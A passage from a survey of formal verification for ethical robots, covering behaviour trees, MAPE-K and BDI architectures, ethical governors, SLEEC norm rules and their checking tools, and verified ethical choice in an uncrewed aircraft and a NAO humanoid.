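The tree's regular structure also makes checking faster. Within one tick, each node runs at most once and in a fixed order, so the checker can treat the tick as a single step. On a test tree with 263 nodes, this cut one check from 53 seconds to about a tenth of a second. Checking a tree with 2,055 nodes took just over two seconds this way, whereas the node-by-node method had already exceeded its five-minute limit at 519 nodes. The single-step method assumes that nothing in the environment changes during a tick, which is reasonable when ticks are fast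 but becomes doubtful as they get slower.

The same behaviour tree diagram can have different meanings in different software libraries. A "sequence" in PyTrees corresponds to a "reactive sequence" in BehaviorTree.cpp. BehaviorTree.cpp also has a sequence with memory, which has no direct counterpart in PyTrees. A verified tree may therefore behave differently when an engineer moves it from one library to the other.

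Serbinowska and colleagues deal with this by generating the formal model and the robot's Python code from one source. They also generate a Haskell version to test whether the model and the Python code agree. Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, goes further by translating the tree into the formal language FIACRE and running that model on the robot in place of the usual engine, so there is no separate implementation of the tree that could differ from the checked model.

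The leaves of a behaviour tree are the hardest part to inspect because the diagram doesn't show what they contain. A leaf labelled "avoid person" would look the same whether it contained two lines of code or a neural network.

### Robots that change themselves

MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge) is an architecture for systems that adapt while they run. The robot in *A MAPE-K-Based Method for Architectural Conformance Checking in Self-Adaptive Systems* follows a wall. It monitors its distance from the wall, analyses whether it has drifted, plans a new wheel power and steering angle, and executes the change. These steps form a loop, and a second loop adjusts its parameters to improve performance.

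The division shows an inspector where adaptation happens and which information it uses, but it does not specify how each part behaves. Labelling a component "Analyse" does not give it a formal meaning. Farrell and colleagues describe MAPE-K as a conceptual reference model and BDI as a model for programming and running agents.

*ROSA* (2025) is a stricter design in which the four components never communicate directly. They read and write a central knowledge base through standard interfaces, so there is one place to look for everything that influenced an adaptation. However, ROSA does not explicitly coordinate the components, so a modeller would have to consider the different orders in which they might read and write.

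The 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop with 30 participants, treats MAPE-K and BDI as complementary. MAPE-K makes the process of adaptation explicit, and BDI makes the reasons for choices explicit. The report sets out four ways to combine them:

| Combination | How it works | Case study |
|---|---|---|
| BDI in the loop | A BDI agent does the analysing and planning in a MAPE-K loop | Pipeline inspection |
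| MAPE-K supervises BDI | The loop changes a running agent's plans, goals or way of choosing between intentions | Underwater and drone missions |
| Layered control | A BDI agent switches between MAPE-K controllers, such as one for each phase of a mission | None given |
| BDI safety shell | A BDI agent intercepts unsafe actions by a learned or reactive controller | Nuclear inspection |

Some of these combinations are easier to verify than others. If a MAPE-K loop can rewrite an agent's plans, a proof about the agent stops applying at the first rewrite, unless the loop can only choose from plans already checked. A safety shell can stay fixed while the controller beneath it learns. With layered control, one can check when the agent switches controllers, but each controller still needs its own analysis. Farrell and colleagues list the formalisation and verification of all four as future research,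 so for now the combinations are only design proposals.

### The ethical governor

Separate components that intercept actions came into robot ethics through the military. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning to the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech. Arkin's group designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

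The governor sat between the software that proposed actions and the hardware that carried them out. When a proposed action involved lethal force, the governor gathered evidence about the situation and turned it into logical statements. It then compared these with two sets of constraints: prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations drawn from the mission's orders. An attack could go ahead only if no prohibition applied and at least one obligation did. For example, one prohibition applied if the robot had identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Each constraint had a plain English description so that the operator could learn why the governor had blocked an attack.

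This separation puts the ethics in one place, so an engineer can retune a weapon's navigation without changing the prohibitions, whereas adjusting the e-puck's steering risked changing its ethics. The separation also leaves less to verify. A proof about the governor holds even if a neural network proposes the actions, provided that every action has to go through the governor.

The architecture was also meant to be general, Arkin told Weng in a Robohub interview, and Arkin's group later adapted the governor to health care, where it monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. More recent designs add learned components. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), for example, proposes a governor for robot arms that combines a continuous risk estimate with a check against explicit rules.

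A governor's decisions are only as reliable as its evidence. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the rules of war depend on telling soldiers from civilians, which even humans find extremely hard when soldiers wear no uniform. A governor that mistakes a civilian for a soldier can apply every rule correctly and still permit a war crime. The satellite's abstraction engine raises the same problem, but with far less at stake.

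The veto is better suited to weapons than to household robots. Blocking a robot's proposal to shoot is a safe default as far as the prohibitions go, but if a person is walking towards a hole, blocking every action lets them fall. Bremner and colleagues therefore argue that an ethical layer must be able to propose actions as well as reject them. Their own layer includes a planner for this purpose and a recorder that logs each decision. They verified the layer's decision rules and ran them on a NAO humanoid robot.

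Another limit is that governors and consequence engines judge only single actions or short plans, as *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out. The paper proposes keeping a running total of how far a robot's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. The e-puck that tried to save two humans and saved neither shows why this might matter.

### How small should the agent be?

Somebody has to verify the component that contains the ethics, whether it is a governor or the main agent. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser asked Fisher whether designers would keep this component small while the rest of the robot grew. Fisher said this was the intention. Formal verification takes substantial resources, and checking a very large agent is likely to be infeasible. In Fisher's approach, separate modules do the planning, and the agent only chooses between the plans they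 produce.

Muehlhauser also questioned whether logical rules stay transparent at scale, comparing them with Bayes nets, which represent how the probabilities of different facts depend on each other. A system with 200 rules may be clearer than a Bayes net with 200 nodes, but it is less obvious that 100,000 rules are clearer than 100,000 nodes. Muehlhauser noted that one can at least query a Bayes net for the probability of a given fact, which is not necessarily possible with a system of rules.

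Fisher replied that high-level rules remain relatively transparent as their number grows, but that the methods of proof scale badly. Fisher also hoped that a logical language could replace the 100,000 nodes with 1,000 rules, or even 100.

BDI agents address the point about queries well, because their beliefs are explicit and AJPF's property language has an operator for checking whether an agent believes a given fact. Fisher's claim about transparency is less convincing. A single rule may be just as readable in a large program as in a small one, but the robot's behaviour also depends on how the rules interact. The Care-O-bot had 31 behaviours, each easy to read, yet it took a model checker to show that the robot might never get to the kitchen. The number of pairs of rules that could interfere with each other rises from 465 with 31 rules to about half a million with 1,000 and about five billion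 with 100,000.

So the case for a small agent is stronger than Fisher's answer suggests, because a large agent is harder for people to read as well as for the checker to analyse. But a smaller agent relies more on other modules. If the planning modules offer two routes and label one of them "clear of people", the agent can choose that route for a good, fully logged reason even though nobody has verified the label.

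## How is an ethical constraint written so that a computer can check it?

A proof that M ⊨ φ requires a property φ as well as a model M. The bedroom constraint fitted into one short formula because it had no deadline and no exceptions, but most norms have both. A care robot that opens the curtains on request should probably refuse while the person is undressed, but perhaps open them anyway if refusing would badly upset the person. Researchers at the University of York and their collaborators have developed SLEEC rules for norms like this, and software to check the rules.

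### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and Arvind (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, proposed a way for ethicists, lawyers, engineers and other experts to turn a broad principle into a rule. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, summarise the steps:

1. Identify the principles that matter, such as autonomy and privacy.
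2. List what the robot can do.
3. Draft a preliminary rule.
4. Look for conflicts between the rule and the robot's capabilities, resolve them, refine the rule and look again.

The standard example is a nursing-home robot that can open curtains. Respect for autonomy suggests that it should open them when the user asks. Doing so would compromise the user's privacy if they are undressed, so the experts add an exception in which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Refusing could be cruel if the user is already highly distressed, so they add a further exception in which the robot opens the curtains anyway.

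Principles such as autonomy are too abstract for a robot to detect. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, therefore recommend finding a proxy for each principle. Assent can stand in for autonomy, for example, because a robot with voice recognition can ask for it. While looking for proxies, developers may find that the robot needs a new capability, or that it should lose one, such as a camera that intrudes on privacy. If they find no workable combination of rules and capabilities, they should cancel the project, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

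Troquard and colleagues translate the finished curtain rule into propositional logic. Let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. Let o, n and s be the robot's duties to open the curtains, not to open them and to say why. The rule becomes:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Given a, ¬d and ¬h, an ordinary logic solver derives n and s. But the formula does not represent time, so a robot that opened the curtains the following week would satisfy it.

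### The SLEEC language

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a language that adds deadlines. Its basic terms are events and measures. An event, such as a request or an alarm sounding, happens at an instant. A measure is a value the robot can read whenever it needs to. It can be true or false, a number, or a point on a scale such as low, medium and high.

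With simplified names, their version of the curtain rule for a robot that helps people dress is:

> **when** CurtainRequest **then** OpenCurtains **within** 60 seconds
> **unless** undressed **then** Refuse **within** 30 seconds
> **unless** distress > medium **then** OpenCurtains **within** 60 seconds

The other main keywords are "otherwise" and "not". "Otherwise" gives a fallback for a missed deadline. For example, a firefighting drone that starts filming near a person must sound an alarm within two seconds; otherwise, it must go home. This covers the case where the loudspeaker is broken. "Not" forbids an event for a stated time, as in a rule that the drone must not go home within five minutes of sounding its alarm.

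Lawyers, ethicists and psychologists helped to design the language, and strongly preferred "unless" to nested if-then-else statements. Five experts then wrote rules with it and found it intuitive, but they could not forbid something permanently, had to replace phrases like "in a few minutes" with numbers, and could not require two events in one response. Because of the last limit, the curtain rule now has the robot refuse but no longer gives it a separate duty to explain why.

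### An alarm, unless, unless

Getir Yaman and colleagues also give the drone this rule:

> **when** CameraStart **then** SoundAlarm
> **unless** personNearby **then** GoHome
> **unless** temperature > 35

The alarm warns people that the drone is filming. If someone is close by, the noise would be antisocial, so the drone should leave. A temperature above 35 °C suggests a fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy, so the drone may film freely.

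Researchers have interpreted this rule in two ways. Getir Yaman and colleagues apply the last exception whose condition is true. Troquard and colleagues treat each exception as modifying the one before it, so the temperature matters only if a person is nearby.

| Person near? | Temperature | Last true exception wins | Each exception modifies the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 35 °C or below | Sound alarm | Sound alarm |
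| Yes | 35 °C or below | Go home | Go home |
| No | Above 35 °C | Nothing required | Sound alarm |
| Yes | Above 35 °C | Nothing required | Nothing required |

The difference already affects working code. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, borrow the drone rule and explain it in much the same words as Getir Yaman and colleagues, but their program follows Troquard's reading, so it requires an alarm at 40 °C when nobody is near. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, give both readings on one page. According to their text, the last exception whose condition holds applies, but their formula also requires every earlier condition to hold.

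The problem does not show up in the curtain example because the last exception restores the original duty. On either reading, the robot opens the curtains for a user who is dressed and distressed.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for a rehabilitation robot whose effect depends on the choice of reading. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. On Troquard's reading, which this robot uses, the robot shows the next exercise to a patient who completes every repetition but gets hurt. On the other reading, it alerts the nurse. De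 Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's main program. But moving the same text to a tool that uses the other reading would change when the robot alerts a nurse.

Troquard and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the brackets could be placed differently. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) raises a related objection to treating "unless" as a plain "or", since p ∨ q ∨ r is not equivalent to (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r). In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, curly brackets can show what an exception applies to, and rule writers would be wise to use them.

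An "unless" clause that states no response can also cause errors. One rule for the dressing robot requires it to call support within a minute of a fall, unless the user does not assent, unless there is an emergency. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain the rule as requiring assent except in emergencies. In their semantics, however, an exception with no response cancels the duty instead of restoring the original one. As printed, the rule therefore requires nothing in an emergency, and a robot that left the user on the floor would comply. Repeating the duty to call support in the last clause would fix this.

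### Rules as processes with a clock

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate rules into tock-CSP, a version of the process algebra CSP, so that they can be checked automatically. Tock-CSP adds a special event, *tock*, that marks the passing of one unit of time, which is one second in their tool.

Each rule becomes a process that alternates between waiting for its trigger and monitoring the response. Take the rule that the drone must sound its alarm within two seconds if it starts filming near a person:

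1. The process waits for CameraStart. Until then, the alarm may sound at any time.
2. When CameraStart happens, the process reads personNearby immediately, before any tock. If the value is false, it goes back to waiting.
3. If the value is true, the process allows at most two tocks before SoundAlarm.
4. After the alarm, it goes back to waiting.

The sequence *CameraStart, personNearby.true, tock, SoundAlarm* is therefore a trace of the rule. A sequence with three tocks before the alarm is not.

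The other keywords have similar translations. "Not GoHome within 5 minutes" becomes a process that lets 300 tocks pass without allowing GoHome. A chain of exceptions becomes nested conditions, with the last exception checked first. For the drone's filming rule, the process first checks whether the temperature is above 35 °C, then whether a person is near, and requires the alarm only if neither is true.

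### Finding conflicts and redundant rules

Two rules conflict if a robot can reach a situation in which it cannot satisfy both. To find such situations, the tool runs the rules' processes in parallel, synchronises them on every event they share and gives them the same measurements. The model checker FDR then searches for a state in which nothing more can happen, or in which only time can pass (the event tock). The rules are free of conflict if every trace of the combined process has a continuation containing some event other than tock.

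Suppose the drone must go home within one minute if its battery becomes critical and the temperature is below 25 °C. This rule conflicts with the ban on going home within five minutes of an alarm. FDR's counterexample starts with a critical battery at 20 °C. The alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the drone must go home at once, but the ban still has more than four minutes left.

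The translation can also create conflicts that are not in the English rules. Once a rule is triggered, its process blocks every other event the rule mentions until the required response occurs. Getir Yaman and colleagues give two rules that both mention going home and sounding the alarm. In one situation, the first rule requires the drone to go home and the second requires it to sound the alarm. Each process blocks the other's required response, so FDR reports a conflict, although a person reading the rules might reasonably tell the drone to do both.

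A rule is redundant if it permits everything that another rule permits, because it adds no further restriction. For instance, a duty to sound the alarm at some point is redundant if there is already a duty to sound it within two seconds.

The tool compares only pairs of rules that share an event. A set of 21 rules for the dressing robot contains 210 pairs, of which 49 needed checking. With the original deadlines, no ruleset took more than about 38 minutes to check for both problems. Long deadlines slow the checking because measurements can change at every tock, which multiplies the number of states. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made the deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check on the 49 pairs did not finish within six hours.

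Checking the rules two at a time keeps each check small, and the experts found the results easier to handle than a list of problems with the whole set. But pairwise checks can miss a conflict among three rules. Suppose a robot must report a missed pill to a nurse within an hour, must ask the patient before reporting it, and must not wake the patient at night. The robot can obey any two of these rules together, but it cannot obey all three if it notices the missed pill while the patient is asleep for the night.

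### Checking a design against the rules

Once the rules are consistent, the tool can check whether a robot's design obeys them. The design is a RoboChart state machine, which RoboTool translates into tock-CSP. The checker takes each trace of the design and ignores events that the rule does not mention, since the rule does not restrict them. The remaining events must form a trace of the rule, with the same measurements at the same points.

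An early drone design obeyed the two-second alarm rule but broke the five-minute ban on going home. In the counterexample, the drone starts filming at 36 °C with a person nearby and sounds its alarm. One second later its battery becomes critical, and it flies home. The experts later limited the ban to times when the battery is charged, and the design satisfied the revised rule.

The two case studies by Getir Yaman and colleagues produced these results:

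| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 (13 from experts) | 21 (14 from experts) |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after repairs | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules that the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts agreed that every reported conflict and redundancy was real. The dressing robot's conflicts arose because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities. Checking the designs took 14 seconds for the drone and about 14 minutes for four of the dressing robot's rules.

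Most of the repaired rules were never applied to a robot design, because the experts had been free to imagine extra capabilities and many of their rules mentioned things the modelled robots could not do. The case studies are therefore better evidence that experts can write and repair rules than that realistic robots can satisfy a full set of them.

When its battery becomes critical, the drone should normally go home, but if a person is near and the temperature is above a set limit, it should sound the alarm instead. The drone broke this rule because its design sent it home without checking again for people.

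The dressing robot's failure is harder to interpret. If the user abandons dressing, one rule gives the robot two minutes to agree a second attempt with the user, after which it must call support if the user consents. The designers also required the robot to call support within a minute of a fall. In the counterexample, the user falls and agrees to the call, and then the dressing is abandoned. The robot must call within a minute of the fall, but the retry rule blocks the call for two minutes.

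A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict and that the designers should relax it. This seems to be the wrong fix, because the wording of the retry rule does not forbid an earlier call made because of a fall. The call is forbidden only because the translation blocks other events while a rule waits. The rule about falls also has a one-minute deadline, so a slower design could break that rule instead. Rewriting the retry rule to allow calls for other reasons would not delay help for someone who has fallen.

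### Checking the whole set

Calinescu and colleagues describe a home-care robot that must call emergency support within two minutes if the smoke alarm sounds. If it finds someone on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but if the person does not assent, it must not call during those four minutes. The pairwise check finds that these rules conflict if the smoke alarm sounds less than two minutes after the robot finds a person who does not assent, because the robot must then call before the ban ends. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict.

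But an unconscious person cannot assent either, so the ban also applies to someone who urgently needs help. Comparing pairs of rules cannot reveal this problem, because the conflict is between one rule and the robot's purpose. LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool from the University of Toronto, detects it. The repaired rule applies the ban only to responsive people, so the robot must be able to ask whether someone is okay and recognise an answer. Even with this repair, a conscious person's refusal holds for only a minute, after which neither rule forbids the call.

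Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, explain that the tool translates the entire ruleset into first-order logic, which can make statements about all or some objects, and asks a solver whether certain situations are possible. It looks for five kinds of problem:

- **Vacuous conflict:** triggering a rule always leads to a violation.
- **Situational conflict:** triggering it leads to a violation in some situations.
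- **Redundancy:** removing a rule would not permit any new behaviour.
- **Insufficiency:** the robot can obey every rule and still do something undesirable.
- **Over-restriction:** the rules prevent something the robot needs to do.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes using a solver to check whether a rule is redundant. The solver looks for a situation that breaks the rule but satisfies all the others. If there is none, the others already imply the rule. The checks for insufficiency and over-restriction depend on people listing what the robot must never do and what it must remain able to do. The tool can therefore detect when the rules fail to prevent a listed harm, but not when a harm is missing from the list.

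Eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist, wrote 233 rules using an early version of LEGOS-SLEEC, and the tool found 40 problems in them. Kolyakov and colleagues then simplified the tool's explanations, which had shown every measurement at every moment. Four people resolved problems faster with the new version, but the test was tiny and the new version also had auto-completion.

Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete, even without deadlines, so no known method is fast in every case. This may matter little in practice, because Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a typical robot to need tens of rules, not hundreds.

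*SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) adds SLEEC rules to FRET, an existing tool for managing the requirements of safety-critical systems. It follows Troquard's reading of "unless", so a rule with n exceptions becomes n + 1 requirements in temporal logic. Engineers can then check ethical rules together with ordinary engineering requirements, and can use timings such as "until" and "always", which the original SLEEC language lacks.

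SLEECinFRET mainly checks for realisability, which means that some robot could meet the requirements whatever its surroundings do. For example, one rule requires the robot to open the window on request unless the user is undressed, while an engineering requirement forbids opening it in freezing weather. A simple consistency check would pass these because both can be met at once, such as on a warm day. But no robot can satisfy both if a dressed user asks in freezing weather. Once the rule excludes that case, the requirements become realisable, and the tool generates 13 test cases for them. SLEECinFRET does not check for redundancy or insufficiency, and it does not support "otherwise" in rules.

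Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues want rules that can also run on the robot. Their *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (2026) expresses SLEEC rules as abstract state machines, which describe a program by how each step updates its data. The researchers check the rules for conflicts and redundancy, and add delayed responses and an "unless–until" clause that suspends a rule temporarily. The robot can use the same model to select the required responses as it operates, so nobody has to rewrite the rules in another language and risk changing their meaning. The rehabilitation robot uses nine rules in this way, and De Sanctis and colleagues report that doing so added negligible delay in simulation and on a real robot.

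The tock-CSP tool best suits a designer with a RoboChart model because it checks the design itself against the rules. LEGOS-SLEEC is more useful earlier, while experts are still debating what the rules should be.

### What deontic logic adds

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Op means "p is obligatory", so O¬p means "p is forbidden". In standard deontic logic, p is permitted if it is not forbidden, which is written Pp = ¬O¬p.

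The operator O distinguishes a duty not to open the window, O¬open, from the absence of a duty to open it, ¬Oopen. Mirani and colleagues and Troquard and colleagues make the same distinction by using a separate variable for the duty not to open. But classical logic treats the variables for the two duties as unrelated, so unless someone adds a constraint, a robot could have a duty to open the window and a duty not to open it without any contradiction. Standard deontic logic rules out having both Op and O¬p.

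Deontic logic can also state a permission that applies across rules, whereas a SLEEC exception only switches off the rule it belongs to. If the drone films near a person at 36 °C, the exception switches off the filming rule, but the two-second rule still requires an alarm. A separate norm permitting the drone to film without an alarm would contradict the two-second rule, and a checker could report the contradiction.

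Some deontic logics can also express what a robot should do after it has done wrong. For example, a robot that walks in on someone dressing should leave and apologise, even though it should not have entered. In the SLEEC language, "otherwise" applies only to missed deadlines, so it cannot specify what a robot should do after breaking a prohibition. A separate rule could require an apology, but a checker would still reject any trace in which the robot broke the prohibition, whether or not it apologised.

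Troquard and colleagues argue that classical logic is enough for the kind of rules Townsend and colleagues elicit, and that it is practical because many solvers already exist for it. They accept that specialised logics are valuable for more complex norms.

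## How is a robot's decision-making checked against its ethical rules?

A checker for SLEEC rules reports an error whenever a design can break a rule. But sometimes every option open to a robot breaks one. An aircraft nearly out of fuel must land, even if every site within reach puts something at risk. Nobody can prove that such an aircraft will obey all its rules, but it may be possible to prove that it will break the least serious one. Researchers have proved this for the software of a hypothetical uncrewed aircraft and for a humanoid robot in a laboratory.

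### The least bad place to land

Society relies on human pilots to break the Rules of the Air when a life depends on it. To give an uncrewed aircraft similar discretion, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a BDI agent that compares its options by how unethical they are (*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, 2016). Their paper *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* describes the prototype, which they wrote in an agent language called Ethan.

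For most of a flight, the agent does no ethical reasoning. It follows plans that its programmers wrote in advance, and the design assumes that these plans have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. Ethical reasoning begins when no plan fits the situation or when a plan has failed. The agent then asks a separate planning program for new plans, and the planner labels each one with the principles it might violate. The agent never gives the planner its ranking of those principles, because the designers wanted the aircraft to be able to keep its priorities private.

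Dennis and Fisher list the four general principles from the 2016 study. From most to least serious, they are:

1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft itself.
4. Do not damage property.

The agent cannot apply these directly. Moving ten metres to the left might hit someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Each phase of flight therefore has its own list of concrete concerns, ranked with higher numbers for more serious ones.

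According to Dennis's *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, the agent compares two plans by first setting aside the concerns that both violate. The plan that violates the most serious remaining concern is worse. If the two plans' most serious remaining concerns are equally bad, the plan that violates more concerns is worse.

When fuel runs low, the options are as follows. The ranks come from the prototype, and Dennis and Fisher's account adds the empty field.

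| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent chooses the empty field if it can, then the road, then the power lines. The road and the power lines both put infrastructure at risk and break the low-flying rule, but the power lines also endanger objects on the ground and the aircraft. The field with people comes last because it is the only option with rank 5.

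Without the concrete ranks, the road and the power lines would tie, because Dennis and Fisher label both simply as risks to property under the four general principles.

The comparison also leaves out how severe or probable a violation would be, because Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan might violate a concern. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person therefore ranks as worse than a plan certain to destroy a power line. A regulator might accept that ranking, but it would be harder to defend if the power line supplied a hospital.

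### How AJPF searches

The model checker AJPF is part of the MCAPL toolkit, which also contains Java components for building interpreters for agent languages. AJPF runs the agent inside one of these interpreters. A small program called the verification environment replaces the rest of the world and supplies the agent's inputs.

Whenever the agent reads its sensors, the verification environment picks one of the possible inputs. AJPF records the choice and runs the agent until it finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already explored. AJPF then returns to the most recent choice and supplies a different input. It repeats this until it has tried every input at every choice, checking the property along the way. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that this happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

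Dennis describes three searches on the aircraft, each with a different source of variation:

- The plans had no names or details, and AJPF tried every combination of violated concerns. The agent always picked the least unethical plan.
- The landing sites and their consequences were fixed, and AJPF varied which sites were available. The agent landed on the road only if no field was available to land in.
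- The plans and their consequences were fixed, and AJPF varied whether each plan worked. The agent again always picked the least unethical choice.

The second search is tiny, because four sites give only 15 combinations with at least one site available. But it answers a question that a pilot or regulator might ask, which a search over anonymous plans is less likely to do.

### The aircraft that keeps coming

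The prototype's verification used the third kind of search, on a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn. The agent turns right, but the intruder keeps coming, and the agent has no other lawful plan. The planner offers three more:

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
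| Emergency landing | Low-flying rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. If the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base. During verification, the intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so AJPF checked every order in which the agent might try the plans.

For each of the four concerns, Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the chosen plan violates that concern, every untried plan violates it or another at least as serious. Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

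These four properties do not guarantee that the agent chooses the most ethical plan. Suppose turning left has failed and the agent makes an emergency landing instead of returning to base. That is the wrong choice, because the landing violates two extra concerns. But all four properties still hold, because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft, the most serious concern. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan.

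The ranks are another weak point. In a third scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on into an aircraft with people on board. According to the text, the agent turns left because a collision with a crewed aircraft has rank 4 and damage to the lights only rank 2. The abridged code printed beside the text lists the ranks in reverse, so an agent that used those numbers would carry straight on.

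The reversed ranking is probably a misprint, but a proof about anonymous plans wouldn't catch it, because an agent with reversed ranks would still follow them perfectly. Someone who checked the runway scenario by name would notice the mistake at once. The low-fuel and brake-failure scenarios also both rank damage to property above damage to the aircraft, the opposite of the general list, though this doesn't affect any of the choices in those scenarios.

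The 2016 article claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs include the planner's labels, and in the prototype the planner was a hard-coded stand-in for each scenario. Bremner and colleagues add that the whole system was hypothetical and written in a special-purpose language. They set out to verify an existing robot, in a language that roboticists use.

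### A robot that steps into the way

The robot whose governor ranks tasks by Asimov's laws is a NAO, a small humanoid. Each task is a place for the robot to walk to. A second NAO played the human. Bremner and colleagues put the ethical layer between the software that proposes tasks and the software that turns a task into movements.

The layer re-evaluates the robot's options about once a second. Its simulation module first predicts what would happen if the robot carried out each proposed task. It assumes the human is walking in a straight line towards an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and will stop if the robot comes within half a metre. For each task it calculates several measures, including how close the human and the robot would come to danger and how far the robot would end up from its objective.

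If every proposed task would leave the human too close to danger, the decision module calls the planner module, which adds three tasks. Each is a point on the human's predicted path. One is the earliest point the robot can reach in time, and the others are further along. The simulation module evaluates these too, and the decision module then picks one task from the full set. A logging module records the measurements, the robot's beliefs and the rule it applied, so that people can reconstruct the decision later.

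The earlier consequence engine on the e-puck combined its measurements into one score. The NAO's decision module keeps them apart and compares tasks lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words: the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The order of comparison is:

1. how far the human stays from danger
2. how close the robot gets to the place a human has ordered it to go, if there is an order
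3. how far the robot stays from danger
4. how far the robot has to walk, if the human is close to danger, or how long it can wait at the meeting point, if the human is not.

The first three stand for Asimov's laws, and the fourth is a practical addition. A NAO sometimes falls over, so a short walk is safer when there is little time. A long wait also leaves room for errors in the prediction.

A strict dictionary order would be absurdly sensitive. The robot would disobey an order, or walk into danger itself, to keep a person 3.01 metres from a hazard instead of 3 metres. Bremner and colleagues avoid this with thresholds. If d(t) is the distance between the human and the danger under task t, and the threshold is 1.5 metres, their rule amounts to comparing

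s(t) = min(d(t), 1.5)

Two tasks that would leave the human 1.6 and 3 metres away both score 1.5, so the robot chooses between them according to its orders. If the distances are 1.2 and 0.8 metres, the scores differ and the robot chooses the first task, whatever its orders are.

The thresholds are part of the robot's ethics. Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for danger to the robot would make it more likely to protect itself. But each threshold has a clear label and meaning, unlike a weight in a sum.

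### Five trials

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two objects, one designated dangerous and the other safe. The robot walked at about four centimetres a second, twice as fast as the second robot, which played the human.

| Trial | Human | Robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | Dangerous object, on its own account | Went to the safe object |
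| Obedience | Stands still | Dangerous object, by order | Went to the dangerous object |
| Rescue | Walks towards danger | Safe object, on its own account | Intercepted the human, then went to the safe object |
| Rescue despite an order | Walks towards danger | Dangerous object, by order | Intercepted the human, then obeyed |
| Rescue with the practical rules | Walks towards danger | Safe object, on its own account | Intercepted the human further along, then went to the safe object |

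The practical rules were switched off in the first four trials. In the simple rescue, the robot compared five tasks: walking to either object or to any of the three meeting points. Walking to either object or to the furthest meeting point would have let the human come within 1.5 metres of the danger. Of the other two points, the robot chose the one further from the danger to protect itself. It had misjudged the walking times and ended up approaching from the side, but it still got there because it kept revising its plan.

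With the practical rules on and the thresholds lowered to one metre, the robot chose the second meeting point, where it could wait longer. This time it was standing on the human's path when the human arrived. The interception was better but happened much closer to the danger. A rule that Bremner and colleagues added for robustness had reduced the human's safety margin, and the lower threshold allowed this reduction.

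They report one run of each trial as representative of several. These runs show that the design can work on a physical robot, but not how often it fails.

### Asimov's laws in temporal logic

For the proof, let chosen(a) mean that the agent believes task a is its current task. Let safer(a, b) mean that a is better than b for the human, obeys(a, b) that a is better at carrying out the order, and survives(a, b) that a is better for the robot, always after applying the thresholds. For any two tasks a and b, the three properties are:

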